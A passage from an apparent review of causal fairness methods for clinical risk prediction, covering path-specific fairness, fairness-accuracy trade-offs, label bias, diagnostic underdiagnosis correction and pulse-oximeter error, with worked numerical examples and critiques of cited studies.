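| Direct effect removed | 0.5 + W | 1.25 | 1 |
| Sex deleted, W refitted | 0.4 + 1.2W | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Sex removed entirely by correcting W | 1 + (W − X) | 2 | 0 |
| Sex removed entirely by discarding W | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The unconstrained model predicts everything in Y except the noise, so its mean squared error is 1. Removing the direct effect makes each man's prediction half a point too low and each woman's half a point too high, which adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the error.

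Deleting sex and refitting the model gives a slightly lower error. The best slope on W is its covariance with Y divided by its variance, or 1.5/1.25 = 1.2. The variance of Y is 3, so the error is 3 − 1.5²/1.25 = 1.2. The slope is above 1 because patients with a high W are more likely to be male, so it captures part of the missing direct effect. The indirect effect in the predictions is therefore 1.2, compared with 1 in the data. This breaks Plečko and Bareinboim's rule that the remaining effects must match the data. Meeting the rule adds 0.05 to the error.

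The last two models both bring the group difference to zero, but discarding W adds twice as much error as correcting it. Correcting W means subtracting 1 from every man's value, which keeps each patient's deviation from others of the same sex, as with the heart tests earlier. The corrected model is off by 1 point for everyone, too low for men and too high for women, and this adds 1 to the error. Discarding W also removes the individual deviation, which adds another 1.

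In the corrected model, changing the entry for sex from female to male while W stays the same lowers the prediction by 1, and the accompanying change in W raises it by 1. The two effects cancel, so a patient's prediction would be the same had their sex been different. But a developer who penalizes the direct and indirect effects separately would reject this model. The only linear model that sets both effects to zero ignores X and W, and its error is 3. A nonlinear model can meet both conditions with an error of about 2.29, because the conditions restrict only averages. Removing all effects of sex can therefore give an error of 2, about 2.29 or 3 on the same data, depending on how removal is defined and whether the model is linear.

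Plečko and Bareinboim give a similar example with different numbers. Their models have no intercept, so part of the loss comes from predictions that are too high or too low on average. Their printed formula for the fully constrained model also appears to lack a factor of 2 in one term. With the values used here, that formula gives 3.5. The correct figure is 4 without an intercept and 3 when the intercept is refitted.

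### Dividing the loss among pathways

Plečko and Bareinboim call the increase in expected loss from removing one or more effects the path-specific excess loss. If S is the set of effects already removed and S′ is a larger set, then

excess loss from S to S′ = loss of the best model without S′ − loss of the best model without S

The total excess loss is the difference in loss between the model with the direct, indirect and spurious effects all removed and the model with none removed. It equals the sum of the excess losses at each step, since the losses of the intermediate models cancel out. But each pathway's share of the total depends on the order in which the effects are removed.

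In the worked example with W corrected, removing the first effect adds 0.25 to the squared error and removing the second adds 0.75, whether the direct or the indirect effect is removed first. With these numbers, the intermediate model is 0.5 + W in either order. The second removal adds more because the error is squared. Being off by half a point for every patient adds 0.25 and being off by a full point adds 1, so going from half a point to a full point adds 0.75.

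Three effects can be removed in six orders. Plečko and Bareinboim average the accuracy lost by removing each effect over all six orders and prove that this average is the effect's Shapley value, a standard way in game theory to divide a joint result among contributors. In the example, which has only two effects and two orders, the average for each effect is (0.25 + 0.75)/2 = 0.5. The calculation needs a separate model for every combination of removed effects, so three effects require eight models and ten require 1,024.

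They then divide the average reduction in the group difference by the average excess loss and call the result the causal fairness-utility ratio. A high ratio means removing the pathway closes much of the difference with little excess loss. (Their formula gives a reduction a minus sign, omitted here.) In the example, removing either effect reduces the difference by 1 point with an average excess loss of 0.5, so both ratios are 2.

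If the developers discard W instead of correcting it, removing the direct effect still increases the loss by 0.5 on average, but removing the indirect effect increases it by 1.5, and the ratio for the indirect effect falls to about 0.67. The disease and the patients are the same, so the difference comes entirely from the method. The choice of method can matter in court because, as Plečko and Bareinboim note, some rulings of the European Court of Justice accepted a sufficient loss of accuracy as a justification for using information that correlates with a protected attribute. A company could therefore make an unfair pathway look necessary by choosing a method that loses more accuracy than it needs to.

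The ratio also depends on the units of the loss, so a ratio based on salary errors can't be compared with one based on AUROC. By convention it is zero when the average excess loss is zero, so an intervention that reduces the group difference without increasing the average loss gets the same score as one that doesn't reduce it at all. The ratio is unstable when the excess loss is close to zero, because small errors in the denominator can change its size or even its sign.

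Nagesh and colleagues calculated the ratios for their 299 heart failure patients. Under the expert's graph, the ratios for the indirect and spurious effects were positive and the ratio for the direct effect was negative. Under the discovery algorithm's graph, the spurious ratio was strongly negative and the other two were near zero. The standard deviations were large, so these ratios can't be used to tell which pathway could be removed with the least loss of accuracy.

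### Salaries, reoffending and credit

The main experiment of Plečko and Bareinboim used salary data that the US Census Bureau collected in 2018. The protected attribute was sex, and the outcome was the logarithm of yearly salary. The confounders were age, race and nationality, and the mediators were marital and family status, education and job details. The researchers trained a model for each combination of removed effects, using the penalty and search described earlier, and measured each model's root mean squared error. They repeated the analysis on ten resampled versions of the data to estimate the uncertainty.

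No removal lowered the error. Removing the indirect effect raised it the most, which makes sense because education and occupation strongly predict salary. Removing either the direct or the indirect effect substantially reduced the difference between women and men, but removing the direct effect reduced it the most relative to the change in error. In the scenario built around the data, in which the government wants a tool to set salaries, the designers therefore remove only the direct effect.

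Results were more mixed on two further datasets, where accuracy was measured by AUROC. The first concerned reoffending in Broward County, Florida, with race as the protected attribute. On average, removing the indirect effect lowered AUROC by about 12%, removing the spurious effect lowered it by about 6%, and removing the direct effect barely changed it. The second concerned credit card default, with sex as the protected attribute. Removing the indirect effect lowered AUROC by about 5%, while the losses from removing the direct and spurious effects were indistinguishable from zero. The eight credit models formed two groups, those that kept the indirect effect and those that removed it, and performance was about the same within each group.

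Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that fairness and utility are "almost always in tension", but in their results three of the nine removals caused no clear loss of accuracy. For the credit data, they explain this by noting that the direct and spurious effects were already close to zero. A more exact conclusion would be that removing an effect reduces accuracy when the effect is present. None of the three datasets is clinical, so the sizes of the losses are a poor guide to what would happen when predicting heart attacks, especially if health records are as redundant as Kashyap and colleagues suggest.

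Removing the direct effect reduced accuracy relatively little in all three datasets. *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (2025), a review, likewise reports that removing direct effects often reduces disparity substantially with little loss of accuracy. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) gives the general reason to prefer selective removal: a model loses accuracy when it has to ignore correlations that help it predict. In the worked example, removing only the direct effect worsens performance by 0.25, compared with at least 1 for removing all influence of sex.

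### When fairness must hold for each person

Stricter causal rules can lead to much larger losses. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) examines decisions about who receives something scarce, such as a college place. In its simulation of 100,000 applicants, race affects educational opportunities, which affect both college preparation and test scores. The admissions committee sees only race and the test score. It considers race's influence through preparation legitimate, but not the influence that goes directly from opportunities to the score, for example through access to test coaching.

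The fairness rule required the chance of admission for each group of applicants with identical records to stay the same if their race changed along the unfair path. Only a lottery that gave every applicant the same chance, whatever their score, satisfied this rule.

If every score is possible in the imagined world where an applicant's race differs along the unfair path, the rule gives all applicants the same chance of admission. It requires each applicant's current chance to equal their average chance over the scores they could have had in that world. For the applicants with the highest chance, the average can be that high only if every score in it gives the same chance. All applicants of the other race must therefore have that highest chance, and applying the rule to everyone else gives them that chance too. A hospital that followed such a rule could end up allocating cardiac tests by lottery.

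The exception is a protected attribute that shifts the score by the same amount for everyone. The committee can then use thresholds that differ by that amount. Correcting W works so well in the worked example because being male adds exactly 1 to each patient's W. If being male added nothing for some patients and 2 for others, no single correction would be right for all of them.

Nilforoshan and colleagues also proved more generally that, for almost every possible distribution of the data, a policy that satisfies path-specific fairness has an alternative that every decision-maker in a large class would prefer. In the admissions example, this class includes people who care only about how many students graduate and people who also want a more diverse student body. An alternative policy produced more graduates and more students from the disadvantaged group. The theorem doesn't show how much better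 the alternative is, so the loss could be tiny in a particular case.

It also doesn't cover every definition of path-specific fairness. The lottery result requires the rule to hold for each set of identical records, and the broader theorem, as stated, requires it to hold separately in at least two subgroups. Plečko and Bareinboim's requirement is much weaker because it restricts only averages over the whole population. A developer can meet it and still give different predictions to patients with different laboratory values, but opposite effects in different subgroups can cancel in the average, as in the hiring example.

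### Evidence that the cost can be negligible

In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) found almost no loss of accuracy from making predictions fairer in four settings where an organization could help only a limited number of cases. A Kansas county had room for 500 people in a mental health program meant to keep them out of jail. San Jose was choosing which apartment buildings to inspect, and El Salvador's education ministry was looking for 10,000 students at risk of dropping out. The fourth setting, based on public data, was a hypothetical program to help 1,000 school crowdfunding projects.

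The researchers aimed for equal opportunity, meaning that the model finds the same share of the people in need in each group. They set a separate threshold for each group, kept the total number selected constant, and tested the thresholds on later data. In the Kansas program, the original models found white people in need at a rate 40% to 100% higher than the rate for Black people in need. The new thresholds made the two rates nearly equal. In all four settings, precision, the share of selected cases that were in need, changed by less than 1 percentage point.

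A threshold policy can achieve this because the people it swaps are similar. Suppose the program replaces 20 of its 500 people, and 45% of those it drops and 40% of those it adds would have returned to jail. It loses 9 correct selections and gains 8, which lowers precision by 0.2 percentage points. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that the short lists helped, since people in need are common just above and just below a high threshold. They expect larger losses when an organization can select many more people, or when the model predicts much worse for one group. Both could apply to a clinical warning system.

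Using separate thresholds for each racial group adds a direct effect of race rather than removing a causal pathway, because two people with identical scores can receive different decisions based on their race. A hospital trying to remove the direct effect of race could not use this method, however little it reduces accuracy.

In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) argue on theoretical grounds that a trade-off between the two need not exist. They also study equal opportunity, and they attribute the trade-off to measurements that separate positive from negative cases less well in one group. In a medical version of their numerical example, test scores average 4 for sick patients of both sexes, 0 for healthy men and 1 for healthy women. Scores in each of these groups are normally distributed with variance 1, and half of each sex is sick.

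The best threshold is 2 for men and 2.5 for women. The model then misses 2.3% of sick men and 6.7% of sick women. Lowering the women's threshold to 2 equalizes the missed-diagnosis rates, but it gives 15.9% of healthy women a false alarm and raises the overall error among women from 6.7% to 9.1%. If healthy women also averaged 0, a threshold of 2 would be best for both sexes, and equalizing the missed-diagnosis rates would not reduce accuracy. Dutta and colleagues prove that such "ideal" data always exist, and they argue that developers should measure accuracy on ideal data.

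The proof shows only that one can describe a population in which the fair model is optimal, not that the actual patients belong to it. If the test really does separate sick from healthy women less well, the extra false alarms are real, and those women will have unnecessary procedures. The basic argument that removing a pathway reduces accuracy still holds, because the theorem changes the population on which the models are compared.

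Their advice on collecting more information is more useful in practice. They prove that an additional measurement improves the separation in a group exactly when it provides information about the disease that the existing measurements don't. Suppose a second, independent test averages 2 in sick women and 1 in healthy women, again with variance 1. The lowest possible error among women falls from 6.7% to 5.7%, and the accuracy lost by matching the men's missed-diagnosis rate falls from 2.4 percentage points to 1.6.

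### How much depends on the constraint

Much of the disagreement about whether fairness reduces accuracy arises because the two sides have different fairness constraints in mind. Plečko and Bareinboim observe that studies finding no trade-off often use equalized odds or calibration. A perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds, but Hardt and colleagues point out that it can violate demographic parity, which requires both groups to have the same flag rate.

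Suppose 100 of 1,000 men and 50 of 1,000 women have a heart attack. A model that flags exactly these 150 people makes no errors and satisfies equalized odds. Demographic parity would require it to flag equal numbers of men and women, so it would make at least 50 errors even with perfect information.

| Constraint | Can a perfect predictor satisfy it? | When does the best real model already satisfy it? |
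|---|---|---|
| Calibration in each group | Yes | When its scores equal the true risks |
| Equalized odds | Yes | When sick patients score alike in both groups, and so do healthy patients |
| Chosen effects removed, others as in the data | Only if the outcome has none of the removed effects | When the removed effects are absent from the data |
| Demographic parity | Only if the outcome is equally common in both groups | When both groups have the same mix of scores |

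*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, by Plečko and Bareinboim, treats the two criteria as ends of a range, set by which causal pathways the analyst considers legitimate. A model that predicts the true risk from all the inputs is calibrated in each group without losing accuracy. If every pathway is legitimate, this model is already fair. If no pathway is legitimate, the predictions must be independent of the protected attribute, which conflicts with calibration in each group unless the outcome is also independent of that attribute. Path-specific fairness covers the cases in between, and accuracy falls further as the analyst removes more and larger effects.

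A perfect predictor would satisfy equalized odds, but that is a weak defense of the criterion when nobody can build one. Than (2026) proves in *No-Free-Fairness* that if some error is unavoidable in a group, any rule with equal average error across groups has an overall error at least as high as the lowest achievable error in that group. Suppose the best possible model is wrong about 20% of women and 10% of men, with equal numbers of each, so its overall error is 15%. Making the error rates equal raises the overall error to at least 20%, because no model can lower the women's rate and the men's rate has to rise to match it.

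Similar fairness constraints can reduce performance by very different amounts. Corbett-Davies and colleagues report that fairness constraints, including equal false positive rates, can substantially reduce public safety in the Broward County data, while Rodolfa and colleagues equalized the share of true cases found in each group and lost almost no accuracy. A hospital can't tell from theory which result to expect, because that depends on how many patients it can flag, how well the records predict the disease in each group, and how strong the removed effects are.

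## When removing a pathway lowers errors

Removing a pathway can lower real errors when a premise of the trade-off argument fails. The recorded diagnoses may be biased, a device may misread one group, the pathway may be a shortcut that stops working at another hospital, or the training sample may be so small that the model overfits. Biased diagnoses are probably the most important case in medicine. They are also the hardest to verify, because a real improvement can look like a loss when the model is tested against the same records.

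### A worked example of label bias

With label bias, the premise that fails is that the labels are correct. Take the earlier example again, in which X is sex (0 for women, 1 for men) and W is a laboratory value equal to X plus noise. Suppose that a patient's true need for care depends only on W, but that doctors take men's complaints more seriously and record one extra point of severity for every man:

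True need = W + noise

Record = true need + X

These records are the same as in the earlier example, so training produces the same models. This example adds only a second standard for judging them.

| Model | Prediction | Squared error against the record | Squared error against true need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | X + W | 1 | 1.5 |
| Direct effect removed | 0.5 + W | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Sex deleted, W refitted | 0.4 + 1.2W | 1.2 | 1.3 |
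| Sex removed entirely by correcting W | 1 + (W − X) | 2 | 1.5 |

Unpredictable noise contributes 1 to every error figure. Measured against true need, the unconstrained model is right on average for women and one point too high for men, which adds 0.5. Removing the direct effect makes predictions half a point too high on average for everyone, which halves the error due to bias to 0.25.

The remaining 0.25 comes from an offset that all patients share. Training matches the average prediction to the average record, which is half a point above the average true need. The offset can't be detected from the data, because the records would look the same if doctors rated men correctly and women a point too low. It does no harm if the hospital treats the 100 patients with the highest scores, since it doesn't change how patients rank. If the hospital treats everyone above a fixed score, the offset causes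 unnecessary treatment, and correcting it requires outside information about the average true need.

Removing the pathway lowers the error against true need by 17%, from 1.5 to 1.25. But an ordinary benchmark compares predictions with the record, so it would show the error rising by 25%, from 1 to 1.25, and a developer who relied on it would keep the worse model.

The benefit also depends on choosing the right pathway. The difference in W between women and men is real in this example, so removing it along with the direct effect puts women a point too high and cancels the gain. If only part of the extra point is bias, removing the direct effect lowers the true error only when bias makes up more than half of that point.

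### When less information predicts better

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, give a general condition for this reversal. Consider people who are alike in every other feature of the model. If a feature goes with a higher recorded outcome among them but a lower true outcome, or the other way round, dropping it reduces the squared error against the truth. (This version of the theorem requires the prediction to be linear in the feature.)

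The main example is arrests. If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one in the more heavily policed area has probably committed fewer offences but is more likely to be arrested again. A similar pattern could arise in health records. If two patients have the same number of diagnoses, the one who sees a doctor far more often may well be healthier, because fewer of that patient's illnesses have gone unnoticed. But that patient will also receive more diagnoses next year, so a model trained on diagnoses gives them the higher score.

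Random recording errors don't have this effect. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that extra information still helps if the record differs from the truth only by independent noise. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) reports a reversal like the one in the worked example. Models with black-box features had lower error against the proxy label, but a model restricted to interpretable, rubric-based features was the most accurate against the truth.

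Constraints on error rates can also undo label bias. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) studies a disadvantaged group in which some true cases are wrongly labelled negative. Suppose the best possible model would flag a set of women, two-thirds of whom are ill, but doctors miss a third of ill women at random. Then only 4/9 of the flagged women have a recorded diagnosis. Since that is less than half, a model that minimizes errors against the records flags none of them.

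Equal opportunity prevents this by requiring the model to find the same share of recorded cases in both groups. Because doctors miss cases in women at random, the recorded cases are a fair sample of the real ones, and the best model satisfies the constraint even on the biased records. Blum and Stangl prove that training under this constraint recovers the best model, provided the bias is not too strong and the other group is large enough. They also assume unlimited data and a disease equally common in both groups. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other data distributions and types of model.

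Two of these assumptions probably fail for heart attack. Men and women may differ in their true risk, and doctors are more likely to miss heart attacks in women with atypical symptoms than in other women. The recorded cases in women would then overrepresent typical symptoms, and a model could find the same share of recorded cases in women as in men while still missing the atypical cases.

### Cost as a stand-in for need

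The best-known medical case of label bias involves a commercial tool that health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found that Black patients were less likely to be enrolled than equally sick white patients. Because access to care was unequal, white patients were more likely to seek treatment, and so cost more at the same level of illness. The researchers proposed predicting a more direct measure of need instead.

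Zanger-Tishler and colleagues asked what a hospital could do if it had only the cost data. They trained two cost-prediction models on the synthetic dataset that the 2019 researchers had released. One used 150 predictors, including demographics and past costs, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. They counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases the following year. The smaller model found more of these patients at every program size and also selected more Black patients.

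The smaller model made better predictions from less information, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing a pathway. The model lost age, sex and past costs as well as race, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from removing race. The measure of need also depends on whether chronic diseases were diagnosed. If Black patients receive fewer diagnoses for the same illness, the comparison probably understates the benefit.

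### Kidney disease and unequal testing

Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, correct the labels instead of constraining the model. Early chronic kidney disease has no symptoms, so a patient whom doctors rarely test can have it for years without a diagnosis. Group membership can therefore affect the record through the risk of disease or the frequency of testing. The researchers block only the path through testing. Their model predicts whether a patient would be diagnosed within a set period if doctors tested them as often as a well-monitored reference group.

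The correction uses a hidden Markov model, a method for inferring a sequence of unseen states from the signals they produce. In each period, a patient is healthy, in an early stage of disease, or in a late stage, and never improves. The patient also has some chance of being tested, which reveals the stage. A positive result counts as a diagnosis and ends the follow-up.

The stage at diagnosis can help reveal undiagnosed cases. Suppose 10% of early-stage patients progress to the late stage in each period. If doctors test 10% of early-stage patients per period, they eventually catch about 53% of them before the disease progresses. If they test 5%, they catch about 34%. An excess of late-stage diagnoses in one group therefore suggests that doctors are testing that group too little.

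For each undiagnosed person outside the reference group, the fitted hidden Markov model uses their test history to estimate the probability that they would have been diagnosed at the reference testing rate. The researchers draw a new outcome for each of these people from that probability and leave existing diagnoses unchanged. They then train an ordinary logistic regression on the corrected outcomes.

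The first test of the method used 50,000 simulated patients, a fifth of them in an underdiagnosed group, and the simulation was repeated 200 times. The evaluation patients came from a simulation in which all groups were tested equally, so the right answer was known. For the underdiagnosed group, the table shows the actual number of cases divided by the number each model predicted. A ratio above 1 means the model underestimates risk.

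| Simulated conditions | Ordinary model | Group membership left out | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 1.34 | 1.30 | 1.01 |
| Tests miss 10% of early and 5% of late cases | 1.33 | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| Disease progresses faster in the underdiagnosed group | 1.28 | 1.30 | 0.90 |
| Some cases are already undiagnosed at the start | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.01 |

The correction works very well when its assumptions hold, but only partly when the tests are imperfect. When the disease progresses faster in the underdiagnosed group, the method treats some of the resulting late diagnoses as a lack of testing and overestimates the group's risk by about 11%. The correction improved calibration but not ranking within each group, where the AUROC was practically the same for all the models.

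The real data came from 123,460 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, who had linked primary care records. Over five years, 3,524 were diagnosed with chronic kidney disease, 2,789 of them at a late stage (stages 3 to 5, with missing stages filled in statistically). Participants were counted as tested without a diagnosis if they had a negative urine test for albumin, a protein that leaks from damaged kidneys.

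According to the fitted model, doctors tested about 2.5% of people with no disease or early disease in each six-month period, compared with 58% of people with late disease. The odds of a test were about ten times higher for people with diabetes and 2.8 times higher for people with hypertension. The odds were 31% lower for women than for men and 49% higher for non-white than for white participants. An estimated 58% of people with the disease had a diagnosis after five years.

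Among people without diabetes, the ratio of observed to predicted cases fell from 1.55 with the ordinary model to 1.01 with the corrected one. Among people with diabetes, it fell from 1.13 to 1.01. A ratio of 1.55 is large enough to change decisions, because a patient with a true risk of 7% would score about 4.5% and fall below a 5% treatment threshold. Across all participants, the AUROC was 0.732 for both models, so a developer who looked only at AUROC would have seen no benefit.

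Leaving out sex, ethnicity and deprivation made results worse for some groups. The ratio rose from 1.52 to 1.66 for women and from 1.30 to 1.61 for non-white participants. Without these inputs, the model could no longer account for real differences in risk.

These calibration results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers scored all the models against outcomes their own method had imputed. A logistic regression's average prediction matches the average outcome in its training data. The corrected model trained on the imputed outcomes, so its overall ratio had to be close to 1, and the ordinary model's ratio of 1.51 mostly reflects how many cases the method added. Earlier studies provide some outside support, since they agree with both the estimated four years from early to late disease and the share of cases with a diagnosis.

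The study also provides little evidence about protected attributes. The ordinary model underestimated risk almost equally for women (1.52) and men (1.51), and the correction left the coefficient for being female at 0.219. The correction mainly affected diabetes, whose coefficient fell from 0.68 to 0.39.

The paper also defines the reference group inconsistently. In the text, the group is white men outside the most deprived fifth who have diabetes, hypertension and cardiovascular disease, but in the printed formula they have none of these conditions. At the average age, the fitted coefficients give a testing rate of about 33% per six months for the group in the text and 1.4% for the group in the formula. Only the higher rate could add so many diagnoses, so the error is probably in the formula.

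The method depends on several further assumptions:

- Tests are always right, and the disease never improves.
- Early disease progresses at the same rate in everyone, whatever their history.
- Testing rates stay constant over time and depend only on disease stage and the chosen patient characteristics.
- Doctors test late-stage patients equally often in every group.

The assumption of equal progression is the most worrying because late diagnoses can come from faster disease progression or from less testing. The researchers imposed it partly because the data can't easily separate these two causes.

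### A device that misreads one group

Pulse oximeters estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, and they tend to read too high in patients with dark skin. The effect of removing a pathway depends on whether the reading is only an input to the model or also determines the label. Suppose the device reads 3 points too high for Black patients. If the reading is only an input and the labels are correct, a model given the patient's race can learn to subtract 3, and removing the direct effect of race would eliminate this correction. If the label comes from the reading, for example because doctors gave oxygen only to patients with readings below 88%, some labels are wrong, and the model learns to miss Black patients whose oxygen is dangerously low.

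Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, estimated how much this error affects the use of mechanical ventilators through a breathing tube. They divided the mediators into two sets. V holds the oximeter reading, the more accurate oxygen level from an arterial blood sample, and the difference between them. W holds other measurements after admission, such as laboratory values, temperature and breathing rate. Age, sex and earlier illness are confounders. With x₀ for white and x₁ for Black, the effect through V is

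E[Y(x₁)] − E[Y(x₁, V(x₀, W(x₁)))]

The first term is the average outcome if every patient were Black. The second changes only the oxygen measurements, to those of a white patient with the same W. This separates the oxygen measurements from other differences in patients' condition, whereas a single group of mediators would mix them together. When the researchers ignored W, the estimated disparity could grow or change direction.

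The researchers applied the method to 37,222 intensive care admissions from hospitals across the United States (the eICU database) and 4,897 from one hospital in Boston (MIMIC-IV).

| Effect through oxygen measurements, Black relative to white patients | eICU | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients ventilated | −0.21 percentage points | −0.46 percentage points |
| Duration of first ventilation | +2.3 hours | +7.4 hours |

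The effect on who receives ventilation is small, about two fewer patients per 1,000 in the first database and five fewer in the second. The effect on duration is larger, especially in Boston, but its meaning is unclear because longer ventilation could result from a delayed start, sicker patients or differences in end-of-life care.

The reported precision is also doubtful. The 95% interval for the eICU ventilation rate runs from −0.23 to −0.19 points. In a test on partly simulated eICU data, where the true effect was zero, the same estimator returned 0.3 points with a standard error of 0.7. The narrow interval may reflect the uncertainty in the average of the 500 resampled estimates, not in the effect.

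The estimates also may not isolate the device's error. V contains the patient's actual oxygen level, so the path also carries real differences in oxygenation. The analysis included only patients with a matching arterial blood sample. Their doctors could check the device against an accurate measurement, which could make the effect look smaller than it is elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden common cause of W and V would make the effect impossible to estimate. Severe lung disease is an obvious candidate because it changes both breathing rate and blood oxygen.

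The study examined doctors' decisions and didn't train a debiased classifier. If the estimates are right, removing this path from a model that predicts who will be ventilated would change the average prediction for Black patients by less than half a percentage point.

### Shortcuts and small samples

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts well in the training data for a reason that doesn't hold elsewhere. It can cause errors when the test patients come from a different population than the training patients. *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* cites a well-known example in which models rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. These patients had done well because the training hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the score to decide whom to treat could have withheld the care that had kept them safe.

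The worked example can also represent a shortcut. Suppose men at the first hospital really are a point sicker than women with the same W, because a specialist clinic refers the worst male cases there. At a second hospital with no such clinic, the unconstrained model has an error of 1.5 and the model without the direct effect has an error of 1.25. Removal helps in this example whenever the direct effect at the second hospital is less than half as large as at the first. Unlike the benefit under label bias, this benefit is visible in an ordinary test if the test uses patients from the second hospital.

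Removing the influence of sex or race won't fix a shortcut that depends on another variable. No amount of debiasing for sex would remove the asthma pattern. If the direct effect of sex reflects biology that is the same everywhere, removing that effect makes the model worse at both hospitals.

The premise of unlimited data fails when the sample is small. A model has to estimate the direct effect of sex from the patients it has, and a poor estimate can produce larger errors than leaving the effect out. Suppose there are n patients, half of them men, the noise has variance 1, and the influence of W is already known. Estimating the direct effect adds about 1/n to the expected squared error, while leaving it out adds a quarter of the squared effect. With 100 patients, leaving it out helps only if the effect is smaller than 0.2 points, and it lowers the expected squared error by at most 0.01.

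The gain could be larger in a model with hundreds of inputs. But ordinary regularization, which penalizes all large coefficients, also reduces overfitting and doesn't need a causal graph. A debiased model should therefore be compared with a well-regularized baseline. Otherwise, a general benefit of regularization may be mistaken for a benefit of debiasing.

### Checking the benefit against the truth

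The main objection to claims that removing a pathway lowers real error is that true disease status is rarely observed. In the worked example, the extra point for men could be pure bias or a real difference, and the records would look the same. Removing the direct effect lowers the true error from 1.5 to 1.25 if the point is bias, but raises it from 1 to 1.25 if the point is real. The causal graph can't distinguish the two cases because it has an arrow from sex to the record in both. A developer who assumes that the arrow represents prejudice is therefore also assuming that removing the effect lowers the true error.

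Zanger-Tishler and colleagues acknowledge that choosing features under label bias often rests on assumptions no one can verify. In their study of 25,918 felony arrests, they had to simulate the true offences. Leaving out the neighbourhood improved the predictions under some assumptions and worsened them under others. They suggest testing a wide range of assumptions, or collecting the true outcome for a smaller group of people.

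Blinded relabelling is one way to test whether the extra point for men in the worked example reflects true need or bias. Specialists review a sample of cases without knowing the patient's sex or race, the original diagnosis or the model's score. Their labels are then used to compare true need in men and women with the same W. Men will have about one point more true need if the extra point is real, and the difference will be about zero if it is bias. A sample of 200 women and 200 men would be enough, as it gives a standard error of about 0.1 for this difference.

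Better labels can change the measured disparity considerably. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) compared models that outline structures in medical images against both ordinary and gold-standard labels. The models performed worse for younger patients, with a gap of 0.056 on the ordinary labels and 0.040 on the gold-standard ones, so part of the apparent gap came from the labels, but most of it was real. Relabelling health records has a further limit, because specialists can't recover the result of a test that no one ordered.

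Universal testing avoids this problem by testing everyone, or a random sample, regardless of symptoms or group. It could be used to check the kidney disease study's estimate of undiagnosed cases. If the 3,524 people with a diagnosis are 58% of all cases, about 2,550 others have the disease without knowing it. Testing a random 10,000 of the undiagnosed participants should find roughly 210 cases. A much lower number would mean that the method had overestimated how many cases were undiagnosed. To check whether the correction is right for women, the researchers would need to compare the predicted and actual numbers separately for women and men.

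Later outcomes are easier to obtain. If doctors miss heart disease in women, undiagnosed women whom the debiased model flags should later have more heart attacks or deaths from heart disease than similar women whom it doesn't flag. Deaths and kidney failure are harder to overlook than early disease, although doctors can still record the wrong cause of death. Treatment complicates the comparison, as in the asthma example, because a patient who receives good care may never have the outcome that would have confirmed the model's prediction. The clearest evidence would therefore come from patients whose doctors never saw the score.

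## Results from health records

Researchers who debias models on health records usually test them against the same records. In most of these studies, the outcome is a diagnosis or a doctor's decision, so the results show how an intervention changes a model's agreement with doctors, and only indirectly whether it helps patients. Removing the direct effect of sex or race often left the AUROC almost unchanged, while lowering the indirect effect usually reduced it. Some of that reduction probably came from how the researchers trained their models.

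### Early counterfactual models

Pfohl, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*, made an early attempt to apply counterfactual fairness to hospital records. They took one hospital stay from each of 129,633 adults at Stanford and predicted, on the night of admission, two outcomes: a stay of at least seven days (20% of patients) and death in the hospital (2.3%).

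Their criterion requires a model to give a patient the same prediction as an imagined copy of that patient with a different race, as long as both would have the same outcome. To produce the copies, they trained a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record into hidden variables and can generate a new record from them. They then penalized the predictor for any difference between its predictions for the patient and the copy. In their causal graph, race and the hidden variables together produce the record and the outcome, with no separate mediators. The method therefore acts on the whole influence of race at once and can't exempt a legitimate pathway.

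| Model | AUROC, long stay | AUROC, death |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.851 | 0.893 |
| Penalty weight 0 | 0.843 | 0.859 |
| Penalty weight 0.1 | 0.844 | 0.820 |
| Penalty weight 10 | 0.843 | 0.800 |

The model with a penalty weight of 0 already left out race, and its training could include the generated copies. For long stays, these changes account for the whole drop in AUROC. Raising the weight to 10 cut the remaining difference between patients and their copies about thirtyfold without lowering the AUROC further. For deaths, the penalty caused most of the drop. At each weight, the researchers kept the model with the smallest difference, regardless of its accuracy, so a different way of choosing models might have reduced the drop.

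The fairness of these models depends entirely on the generated copies. An autoencoder can reproduce the real data well and still incorrectly predict what a Black patient's record would have looked like had the patient been white. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that a model could pass their test and still be unfair to real patients.

### Four diseases in two databases

Kashyap and colleagues separated the pathways and compared many more interventions. They used a hospital database covering about 5.3 million patients in New York and a database of insurance claims for 25 million patients on Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes, in 11 US states.

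| Disease | Patients | Database | Protected attribute | Effects to reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | Ischaemic heart disease | Hospital | Sex | Direct and indirect |
| Lupus | A symptom of lupus or a drug for one | Hospital | Sex | Direct |
| Type 2 diabetes | Risk factors such as obesity after age 35 | Hospital | Race | Direct and indirect |
| Schizophrenia | An earlier diagnosis of psychosis | Medicaid | Race | Direct, then spurious |

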